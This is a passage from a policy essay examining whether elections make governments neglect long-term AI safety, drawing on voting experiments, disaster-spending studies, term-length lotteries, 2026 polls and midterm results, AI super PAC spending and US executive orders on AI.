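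Adding competitors had no clear effect in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races are a poor test of the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous, and an even poorer guide to what would happen if more countries joined one.

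### From volunteers to governments

One objection to these experiments is that people may be generous with 50 cents and selfish with larger sums. Hauser and colleagues respond that online players have behaved much like laboratory players in several simple games, even though the laboratory stakes were about ten times higher. This suggests that the difference between $1 and $10 matters little, but it is weak evidence about how a president would act when expecting to lose an election or fearing that another country is about to gain a decisive military advantage.

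The games also involve little waiting. In the intergenerational goods game, the next generation is another group of online workers, and players lose nothing because that group plays later, so the game measures generosity towards strangers more than patience. A voter who would leave 10 units for the next group might still object to paying now for a safeguard whose benefits are twenty years away.

Real voters must also decide whom to believe. Players in the experiments knew the rules, and even those who faced an uncertain limit knew its range. They saw no industry advertisements claiming that the pool would refill however much they took. They also voted on a single question and saw their decision carried out, whereas an election combines AI policy with taxes, health care and other issues.

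A student or online worker in an experiment decides only for themselves or a small group, while a minister answers to a party and to voters, and takes advice from officials who may disagree. This could make governments more careful than the participants, because more people check each decision, or less careful, because nobody feels personally responsible for the result.

Politicians may also think differently from voters. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer and colleagues gave the same kinds of decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent on it. They were also more attached to whichever policy was described as the status quo, and they weighed present against future rewards differently from citizens. The choices were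 again hypothetical, but the study tested politicians directly.

A tendency to persist with failing projects could matter a great deal in an AI race. A government that had spent hundreds of billions on data centres might find it harder to stop than one that had spent nothing, even if the danger were the same. Volunteers in the race experiment started with no investment to protect, so a government may find it harder to slow down than they did.

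## What election records show about voters and terms of office

Election results and legislative records, which involve far higher stakes than experiments, partly support the claim that elections make governments short-sighted. American voters have rewarded presidents for help after a disaster but not for preparing for one, and legislators tend to work harder when they have longer terms. But established democracies show little of the pre-election overspending that early theorists expected, and democracies do not seem more short-sighted than autocracies.

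### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, with spending on disaster preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. They matched this spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using federal accounts that record the purpose and county of each payment.

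In simplified form, their equation for the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party, V, is

V = county effect + year effect + b₁D + b₂ ln(1 + R) + b₃ ln(1 + P) + b₄V₀

D measures disaster damage, R and P are relief and preparedness spending per person over the three years before the election, and V₀ is the vote share of the president's party in the previous election. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. The equation therefore measures whether a county moved towards the president's party when it received more money than usual.

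Relief spending increased the party's vote share. Healy and Malhotra's fuller estimate of b₂ is 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points. On average, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Their estimate of b₃ was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending.

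Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. A 1 per cent increase in spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated the total value of a dollar spent on preparedness at about $15, assuming that defences lose 6 per cent of their value each year and that money could earn 4 per cent elsewhere.

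That figure is very uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105 per cent implies first-cycle savings of anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. It is also an average, and the next project might do less good because governments probably fund the most urgent ones first. But even the low estimate exceeds the dollar spent, yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

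Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their results don't fit Nordhaus's model, in which voters have short memories. Voters responded about as strongly to relief spending over the three years before an election as to relief spending in the final year. They also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably wasn't the main reason voters failed to reward preparedness.

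Voters may reward relief more than preparedness partly because they like receiving money. Only relief paid directly to individuals, businesses and similar recipients gained votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, gained none. Almost all preparedness spending is also collective, as is most of what a government could buy to make AI safer, such as a laboratory for testing frontier models. Voters might ignore this AI safety spending for the same reason, even if its benefits came quickly.

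### Do voters know what they are rewarding?

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* disputes the conclusion that voters care only about disaster relief. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

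Both findings could be right. Respondents in the survey knew what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news and may never hear about a repaired levee. Healy and Malhotra found that larger preparedness projects won no more votes than smaller ones, but they did not measure media coverage. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* also cites evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give them little reason to publicise prevention.

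If ignorance is the problem, publicity might help more than longer terms. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 American communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the governing Democrats' vote share was 1.9 per cent more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle, which struck on the day the next administration cancelled the programme.

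Referendums are a more direct test, because voters know what they are paying for. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found 11 statewide measures on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of statewide measures on all subjects that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. With only 11 measures, one more defeat would have reduced the rate to 73 per cent. Some votes also came soon after a disaster, when support was probably highest.

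Evidence from other countries is mixed. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who stood for re-election between 2008 and 2020 and found that a natural disaster reduced their chances of winning. Prevention plans reduced the harm to local budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for having them.

In Mexico City, by contrast, a programme that helped households cope with water shortages won votes for the party running it. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) found higher support for that party in neighbourhoods that received the programme than in similar ones that did not. They suggest this was because households relied less on inadequate water sources. Households could notice that improvement themselves, whereas people may not notice a French prevention plan until there is a flood.

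Voters' gratitude can outlast an election, but not for long. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude*, found that the German government's response to floods in 2002 raised the main governing party's vote share by 7 percentage points in affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009. If the gain shrank by the same proportion each year from 2002 to 2005, it shrank by more than a third annually.

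Concern about the next disaster can fade too. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, so the figures don't measure the fall exactly, but Healy and Malhotra take it as a sign that even Katrina raised interest in preparedness only temporarily. After an AI accident, voters might likewise welcome an expensive safeguard for only a year or two.

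A disaster may not change voters' priorities. According to the Journal of Politics blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, a survey of more than 600,000 Germans before and after the 2021 floods found that direct exposure had a negligible effect on concern about climate change.

### Lotteries for terms of office

Comparing politicians with long terms to those with short terms is usually misleading, because they hold different jobs or won different elections. A few legislatures have assigned term lengths by lottery, which removes this problem.

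In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, Dal Bó and Rossi (2011) studied two lotteries that set the length of legislators' terms in Argentina. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. To restore the usual staggered elections, Congress drew lots in January 1984 to give half of them two-year terms and half four-year terms. In 2001 it used another lottery to give senators terms of two, four or six years.

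Dal Bó and Rossi compared the legislators' work over the first two years, when everyone was still in office. For the lower house, they combined six measures: floor attendance, committee attendance, work on committee bills, speeches, bills introduced and bills passed. For the Senate, they had only attendance, bills introduced and bills passed. Longer terms raised overall effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the lower house and 0.46 in the Senate (a standard deviation measures how much legislators typically differ from one another).

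J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, gives the separate results in its summary of the study, *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*. Lower-house members with two-year terms attended 79.8 per cent of floor sessions and 50.8 per cent of committee meetings. Among those with four-year terms, attendance was 2.5 percentage points higher for floor sessions and 6.3 points higher for committee meetings. They also got nearly twice as many bills passed, although the difference was less than one bill per member.

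Campaigning does not seem to explain the gap in effort. Senators with six-year terms worked harder than those with four-year terms, even though neither group faced an election during the two years of the study. In the lower house, the gap did not widen in the second year, when members with short terms had to campaign. Dal Bó and Rossi concluded that legislators work harder when they expect to be in office long enough to benefit from it. Consistent with this, longer terms raised effort more among politicians in competitive seats than among those in safe ones, who could already expect to stay.

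*Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2015) examined similar lotteries in the state senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas. When these states redraw their electoral districts, every seat comes up for election, and a lottery then decides which senators serve two years and which serve four. The table gives the average number of bills each senator introduced and the share of votes they missed.

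| Session | Bills, two-year term | Bills, four-year term | Votes missed, two-year term | Votes missed, four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas 2003 | 20.6 | 30.7 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Texas 1993 and 1995 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Texas 2003 | 60.1 | 76.9 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Illinois 2003 | 80.0 | 67.6 | 11.1% | 10.7% |

Only the Arkansas difference in bills and the Texas differences in missed votes were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and each favoured longer terms. Texas also allowed an unusually good check, because its senators worked from January to late March 1993 before drawing lots for two-year or four-year terms. In those months, senators who would draw two-year terms and those who would draw four-year terms missed votes at similar rates, and the gap appeared only after the draw.

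Illinois showed no significant difference in either measure. Titiunik tentatively suggests that this is because Illinois has a full-time legislature with larger staffs, so its senators can campaign without neglecting their other work. National legislatures in rich countries probably resemble Illinois more than Arkansas, whose senate met for about 60 days every two years.

The usual argument for short terms is that they keep politicians close to the voters. Titiunik ranked senators and their districts from liberal to conservative and found that senators with two-year terms were no closer to their districts than those with four-year terms. However, the samples were so small that she could reliably detect only large effects, so shorter terms might still make senators somewhat more responsive.

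### Effort and foresight

None of these measures shows whether a legislator considered the distant future. A senator who never misses a vote may vote against every policy investment, and a bill to subsidise a local factory counts as much as one to protect people in 2060. To measure foresight, researchers would have to classify bills by when their costs and benefits arrive.

Rossi found in *Legislative Effort and Career Paths in the Argentine Congress* that harder-working legislators were more likely to be re-elected. Legislators with longer terms may therefore have been investing in their own careers rather than in the country's future.

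The lotteries show that politicians respond to how long they expect to stay in office, which is the mechanism in the earlier example of an AI safety rule. But lengthening a term from two years to four helps only with projects that pay off within about four years. It gives a selfish legislator no reason to care about a benefit thirty years away.

The lotteries also don't show what would happen if a whole legislature had a longer term. Titiunik warns that legislators might deal with one another differently if everyone's term changed. And the finding that legislators work harder with longer terms is not evidence about the effects of a longer term for a president, who would become harder to remove.

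### Budgets in election years

Some models of the political business cycle predict that governments try to win votes with visible benefits, which should show up in their budgets. Shi and Svensson (2006), in *Political Budget Cycles: Do They Differ Across Countries and Why?*, found that government deficits rose by almost 1 per cent of national income in election years. The increase was larger in developing countries than in rich ones.

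In *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies*, Brender and Drazen (2005) found that the election-year rise in deficits came from countries holding their first few competitive elections. It disappeared when they removed those countries from their sample of 68 democracies. In a later study, they found that election-year deficits did not improve leaders' chances of re-election in any group of countries and reduced them in established democracies. Voters there seem to notice overspending and punish it, the opposite of what Nordhaus's model assumes.

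Published studies probably exaggerate the political budget cycle, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones. In *Political Budget Cycles: Manipulation by Leaders versus Manipulation by Researchers?*, Mandon and Cazals (2019) statistically combined more than a thousand estimates from 46 studies. They concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much less than the published results suggest.

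Governments can change what they spend money on without changing the deficit. In Rogoff's model, for example, a government can shift towards visible spending before an election without borrowing more. So while the absence of a deficit cycle in established democracies is good evidence against reckless overspending, it is only weak evidence that their governments don't neglect the future.

### Democracies and autocracies

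If elections were the main cause of short-termism, governments that don't face competitive elections should plan further ahead. Climate policy is a reasonable test because its costs come long before its benefits, and much of the benefit goes to other countries.

In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They found that democracies made stronger political commitments to international climate cooperation than autocracies did, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

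This gap would be expected if governments sign treaties to please voters and leave the costs to their successors, as in Battaglini and Harstad's model of weak treaties. It may also reflect slow progress by sincere governments, which would have had little to show by 2004 because the Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005 and power stations and cars last for decades. In either case, the results don't suggest that autocracies were more far-sighted.

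Economic growth provides a broader test, because it depends partly on investments that pay off slowly. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years. They also find signs that democracies invest more and provide more schooling. But growth is an imperfect measure of foresight, since a country can also grow by taking risks that harm it later.

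All comparisons of long-term policy between democracies and other countries suffer from selection problems, because countries do not become democracies at random. Wealth is the most obvious difficulty. Suppose that 80 of 100 rich countries and 30 of 100 poor ones are democracies, and that 60 per cent of rich countries and 20 per cent of poor ones adopt some long-term policy, whatever their form of government. About 49 per cent of democracies would then adopt the policy, compared with 29 per cent of other countries, even though democracy had no effect on adoption.

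| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 80, of which 48 adopt the policy | 20, of which 12 adopt it |
| Poor countries | 30, of which 6 adopt it | 70, of which 14 adopt it |
| Share adopting the policy | 49% | 29% |

In this example, democracies appear to be far ahead even though democracy has no effect. Researchers can compare countries with similar incomes, but if democracy makes countries richer, this comparison leaves out part of democracy's real effect.

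Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries often become democracies after an economic slump. Simply comparing growth before and after the change would make some of the recovery look like an effect of democracy, so they adjusted for each country's earlier growth.

State capacity, meaning a government's ability to collect taxes and enforce its rules, also matters. A far-sighted law achieves little if inspectors take bribes. Povitkina (2018), in *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change*, found that more democratic countries had lower carbon emissions only where corruption was low. An autocracy with a capable civil service might therefore outperform a democracy without one, even if elections made no difference.

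Autocrats can have short horizons too. An autocrat with an even chance of losing power in a coup within four years has as much reason to discount the future as a president with an even chance of re-election, and may also lose his freedom or life. Democracies also have freer newspapers and more independent courts, which can expose neglected dangers. Elections could shorten governments' horizons while these institutions lengthen them by more. The comparisons therefore give little reason to think that abolishing elections would make governments more far-sighted, but they can't rule out that elections do some harm.

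These findings are even harder to apply to frontier AI, where the two leading countries are the United States and China. A difference between their policies could come from elections, but also from their industries, their courts or which government thinks it is ahead.

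## What voters want on AI and how they voted in 2026

Most Americans think that AI is moving too fast and that the government does too little to regulate it, but very few name it as their top issue. The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first real test of whether AI could win or lose votes. Voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. But they mainly complained about electricity bills and other local effects, so the result gives politicians only a weak reason to guard against longer-term dangers.

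### What Americans want

The best recent measure of opinion on the pace of AI is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February. It found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. Most of the rest were unsure. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

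Pew also asked about the next 20 years, much longer than any term of office. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16 per cent a positive one. People were less gloomy about their own lives, with 31 per cent expecting a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a report on the same survey, shows that views tilt negative even among younger adults, who will live with AI's effects longest.

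In February, 67 per cent of people surveyed had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in August 2024. This distrust could weaken support for any particular safeguard, since survey experiments suggest that people reject long-term policies largely because they doubt the government will deliver.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said it had done too much. Seventy-seven per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said it had done too little, so a politician in either party could support more regulation without defying most of that party's voters.

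Some of this demand is for protection from losses that people expect soon. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes an Ipsos poll from late January in which 72 per cent agreed that the government should act to prevent AI from destroying jobs, up from 43 per cent in April 2023. Pew's question about pace doesn't distinguish between people who want AI to slow down because they fear a layoff next year and those who fear a catastrophe in 2040.

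### Preferences without a price

People can answer all of these questions without making a trade-off. A respondent can tell Pew that AI is advancing too quickly without saying how much economic growth they would give up to slow it down, or whether they would still want to slow down if China did not. Many people probably want both more safety and a lead over China, so pollsters who ask about each separately will find support for both without learning which one voters would give up.

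Policy advice, too, often avoids choosing between safety and the race with China. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire recommends that the government test advanced models for safety and also maximise the American lead over China. He expects that Americans "will not accept the United States military losing its technological edge". Testing that prediction would require a poll that describes the drawbacks of each option.

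Such a poll might ask whether the government should require six months of safety tests if they cost the average household $200 a year. Other respondents could get the same question with a cost of $50 or $1,000, or with a warning that the tests would halve the country's lead over China. Comparing the groups would show how quickly support falls as the household cost rises or when the lead is at risk. This matters especially for the race claim, because voters who support a safeguard only when it doesn't weaken the country's position abroad would not reward a president for holding back alone.

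### What decides their vote

Gallup (2026) regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. When McGuire wrote his essay, AI policy was not on Gallup's latest list of answers.

AI did little better when pollsters offered it as an option than when they asked an open question, which can miss concerns that people have but don't think of first. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues, including AI. Only 1 per cent chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3 per cent put it second. The cost of living was first or second for 46 per cent.

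In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Just 6 per cent included AI or data centres, while 93 per cent included inflation and the cost of living.

A strong preference on AI may therefore have no effect on a vote. As a rough model, suppose that each issue counts for its importance to the voter multiplied by the difference the voter sees between the candidates:

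effect on the vote = importance × difference between the candidates

Suppose a voter gives the cost of living an importance of 10 and AI an importance of 3. To this voter, candidate A seems better on the cost of living by 1 point, and candidate B seems better on AI by 2 points. Weighted by importance, A wins the vote by 10 to 6, even though the voter prefers B's policy on AI. If the candidates' policies on AI look the same, the issue doesn't affect the vote, however much the voter cares about it.

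Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, surveyed 3,554 adults for Pew from 6 to 12 July 2026. On AI policy, 22 per cent agreed with the Democrats, 23 per cent with the Republicans and 51 per cent with neither. On each of the other eleven issues in the survey, at most 33 per cent agreed with neither party. Either party could gain by offering that 51 per cent an AI policy they wanted, but until one did, these people couldn't use their vote to express a view on AI.

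These polls may understate how much AI matters to voters. A person who fears losing their job to AI might answer "jobs", and one whose electricity bill has risen because of a data centre might answer "the cost of living". A small group can also decide a close race. If 4 per cent of voters care enough about AI to vote on it, and three quarters of them choose the more cautious candidate, that candidate's margin grows by 2 points compared with an even split.

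### The votes on data centres

Voters could express a view more directly on the data centres that AI runs on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction in different ways. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

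Nearly every town could vote against data centres even if four in ten voters had no objection to them. According to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, opposition rose from 49 per cent in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61 per cent in the summer. If opposition averaged 61 per cent across towns, with a standard deviation of 6 points, about 3 per cent of towns would have a majority in favour. That would be one or two towns out of 41, which is about what happened on election night. The 41 places were also probably more hostile than average, because residents who don't mind a data centre have little reason to organise a vote on it.

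Most of the reported objections concern problems that residents would notice quickly. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Critics who spoke to PBS News complained about noise, falling property values and water use. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had linked local opposition to data centres with their demand for electricity.

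In Texas, the argument over data centres was also about taxes. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the Democrat James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end data centres' sales tax exemption, which was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for halting construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented giving billions to data centres while officials said there was no money for schools.

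A vote on a data centre is a poor measure of what voters think about the dangers of AI. If a town turns one down, the company may build it in another town and train the same model there. To learn whether voters object to the cost or fear what the models might do, one could ask if they would still oppose the data centre if the company offered to pay everyone's electricity bill. The offer would probably change the minds of voters worried about cost, but it would not address fears about the models.

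### What the AI industry's money bought

The AI industry spent money on the same elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

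More than a quarter of the $79 million went to one contest, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

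Both candidates were Democrats who wanted safeguards, so the national mood against Republicans can't explain the result, and the result doesn't show whether safeguards win votes. Bores lost with more money behind him than against him, so it isn't clear that the attacks worked. Leading the Future may still have gained something if other legislators conclude that writing an AI law will bring $8 million of hostile advertising. They would then have a reason to avoid the subject even if their voters favoured regulation, and the cause would be lobbying rather than short-sighted voters.

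After the primaries, the networks became more careful. Sledge (2026) analysed federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so its record of wins is almost no evidence that its spending changed results. A committee that backed 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning and 10 with an even chance could expect 43 wins out of 50 even if its spending changed no votes.

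Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since its position was unpopular. But most voters in both parties agreed with Public First that the government was doing too little, so its strategists would presumably have talked about AI safety if they had thought it would move many votes. They could have been wrong, but they had more money at stake than any pollster.

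A few groups did run advertisements about AI. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, ran advertisements in four states about candidates' positions on AI. A conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, paid for one in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican it supported lost, but the group had spent only $81,000 on the race.

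### A bad year for Republicans

It is hard to know how much any of this mattered, because Republicans were losing for other reasons. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,062 adults conducted from 28 September to 4 October. Trump's approval had fallen to 30 per cent, Democrats led by 8 points among registered voters, and 44 per cent of voters thought of their vote as a vote against him. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' leading priorities.

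Voters gave similar answers on election day. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races.

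The following races, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), show why that is hard to confirm. Some of the money went to primaries earlier in the year.

| Race | AI money | Party it favoured | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million | Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million | Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000, from Public First | Republican | Democrat |
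| Maine, Senate | $810,000 | Republican | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000, from Public First | Democrat | Democrat |

The Democrat won each time, whichever side the money was on. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans Public First had supported lost too. White's best-known finding is that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That is even weaker evidence about AI, because about $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

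To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare places where it was a prominent issue with similar places where it was not. Suppose Democrats gained 6 points nationally and 8 points in districts where they campaigned against data centres. At most, 2 of those 8 points could be due to the issue. Even those 2 points might have another cause, because candidates choose their issues and might campaign against data centres only where electricity prices had already made voters angry with the party in power.

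### Caution or electricity bills

The elections could be read as evidence against the claim that voters are short-sighted about AI, and they show at least that a politician can now support strict rules and win. Majorities want AI to slow down, almost every town that voted on a data centre rejected it, and some advocates of strict rules won difficult races. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill.

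The more convincing explanation is that voters reacted mainly to harms they could already see or expected soon. This fits the objections to data centres, the low ranking of AI in lists of issues and the fact that most of Public First's advertising didn't mention safety. El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and affordability. His victory suggests that long-term safeguards might get through an election as part of a package that also offers voters something sooner, though it doesn't show that the ban on superintelligence won him any votes.

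This evidence doesn't prove that voters would refuse to pay for protection against a distant catastrophe, because nobody asked them to pay for it. The measures on the ballot dealt with buildings, and most people thought neither party had an AI policy they agreed with. A statewide vote on a small tax to fund frontier model testing would provide much better evidence, and voters have approved most such measures for disaster preparedness.

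The result also reverses the usual timing, in which a new technology's benefits come before its harms. A data centre brings noise and higher bills to its neighbours now, while the benefits of AI go largely to people elsewhere. Voters who thought only about the next year could therefore slow down AI, at least locally.

Restraint of this kind would be unreliable. It applies to American construction and gives no assurance about China's, so a president who feared losing the race would have a reason to override it, as Trump had already tried to do with state laws on AI. Companies could also weaken it. A company that built its own power station in an empty county would answer most of the complaints voters made in 2026 without making its models any safer.

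## What governments have decided on AI

Governments made many decisions about advanced AI in the year to December 2026, but few require companies to make frontier models safer. American officials usually justified light regulation by citing competition with China. That competition is a real motive, though lobbying explains some of the details better. Elections explain less than one might expect, since most American voters wanted more regulation than they got.

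A stated reason is weak evidence on its own, because few politicians would admit to giving in to a lobby. The table lists other evidence to look for.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Elections | The government puts off costs until after the next vote, or makes cheap and visible gestures before it |
| Rivalry | The government would accept a safeguard if its rivals had to follow it too |
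| Lobbying | The text moves towards what companies asked for |
| Honest doubt | The government pays for tests or research that could settle the question |

These explanations can overlap. A company that dislikes a rule has a strong incentive to warn that the rule will help China, and a president may sincerely agree.

### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that the department considered too onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order imposed no duties on AI companies. A president can't repeal state laws, so they stayed in force unless a court struck them down or the state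 dropped them.

The order gave two main reasons: American companies needed freedom from cumbersome rules to win the AI race, and fifty different sets of state rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups. The second reason has nothing to do with China, and a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. But the order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, so Trump evidently objected to strict rules as well as inconsistent ones.

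As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. This is nearly the opposite of what the electoral claim predicts, because senators who would have to face voters again protected the state laws, while the president who later tried to override them can't run for a third term.

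Rivalry with China and lobbying are both plausible explanations for the order, and it is hard to separate their influence. The order cited the race with China, but it also gave Leading the Future, the super PAC network with donors from the AI industry, much of what the network wanted.

### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in the world's software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, in response, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street's chief executives, and officials began drafting an order on testing such models before their release.

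An early outline asked companies to give the government access 90 days before the public, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to endanger that lead. On 2 June he signed a version that asked for 30 days. (It isn't certain that the version he had refused to sign still asked for 90.)

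The order requires federal agencies to design classified tests, and the National Security Agency to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Companies can decline to take part. The order also forbids agencies from requiring companies to get a licence or approval before releasing a model.

A longer review would have reduced America's lead by less than Trump's reason suggests. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and has to wait an extra 60 days each time. Each model would come out 60 days later, but releases would still be four months apart, because the company can train the next model while the government tests the last. America's lead in released models would shrink by 60 days in total.

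The company had a stronger reason to object than the country did, because it would have had to keep selling an older model for 60 days longer than it wanted to. Defense One reports that the earlier version collapsed after industry complained about overregulation. Lobbying is probably the best explanation for the cut from 90 days to 30.

It doesn't explain why Trump signed an order at all. He had repealed many of President Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo" what it had dismantled. The midterm elections were five months away, but if Trump had been courting voters who wanted more regulation, he probably would have held a signing ceremony, and he didn't.

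The possible harm was now closer, because Mythos already existed and rival models were catching up. Even a government with a short horizon has reason to act on a harm that might come during its current term. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, and it presented the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure from hacking. A short-sighted government would choose these priorities, but so would one that found the evidence on hacking convincing and honestly doubted the more distant dangers.

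### The White House accord

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses it for AI in general.

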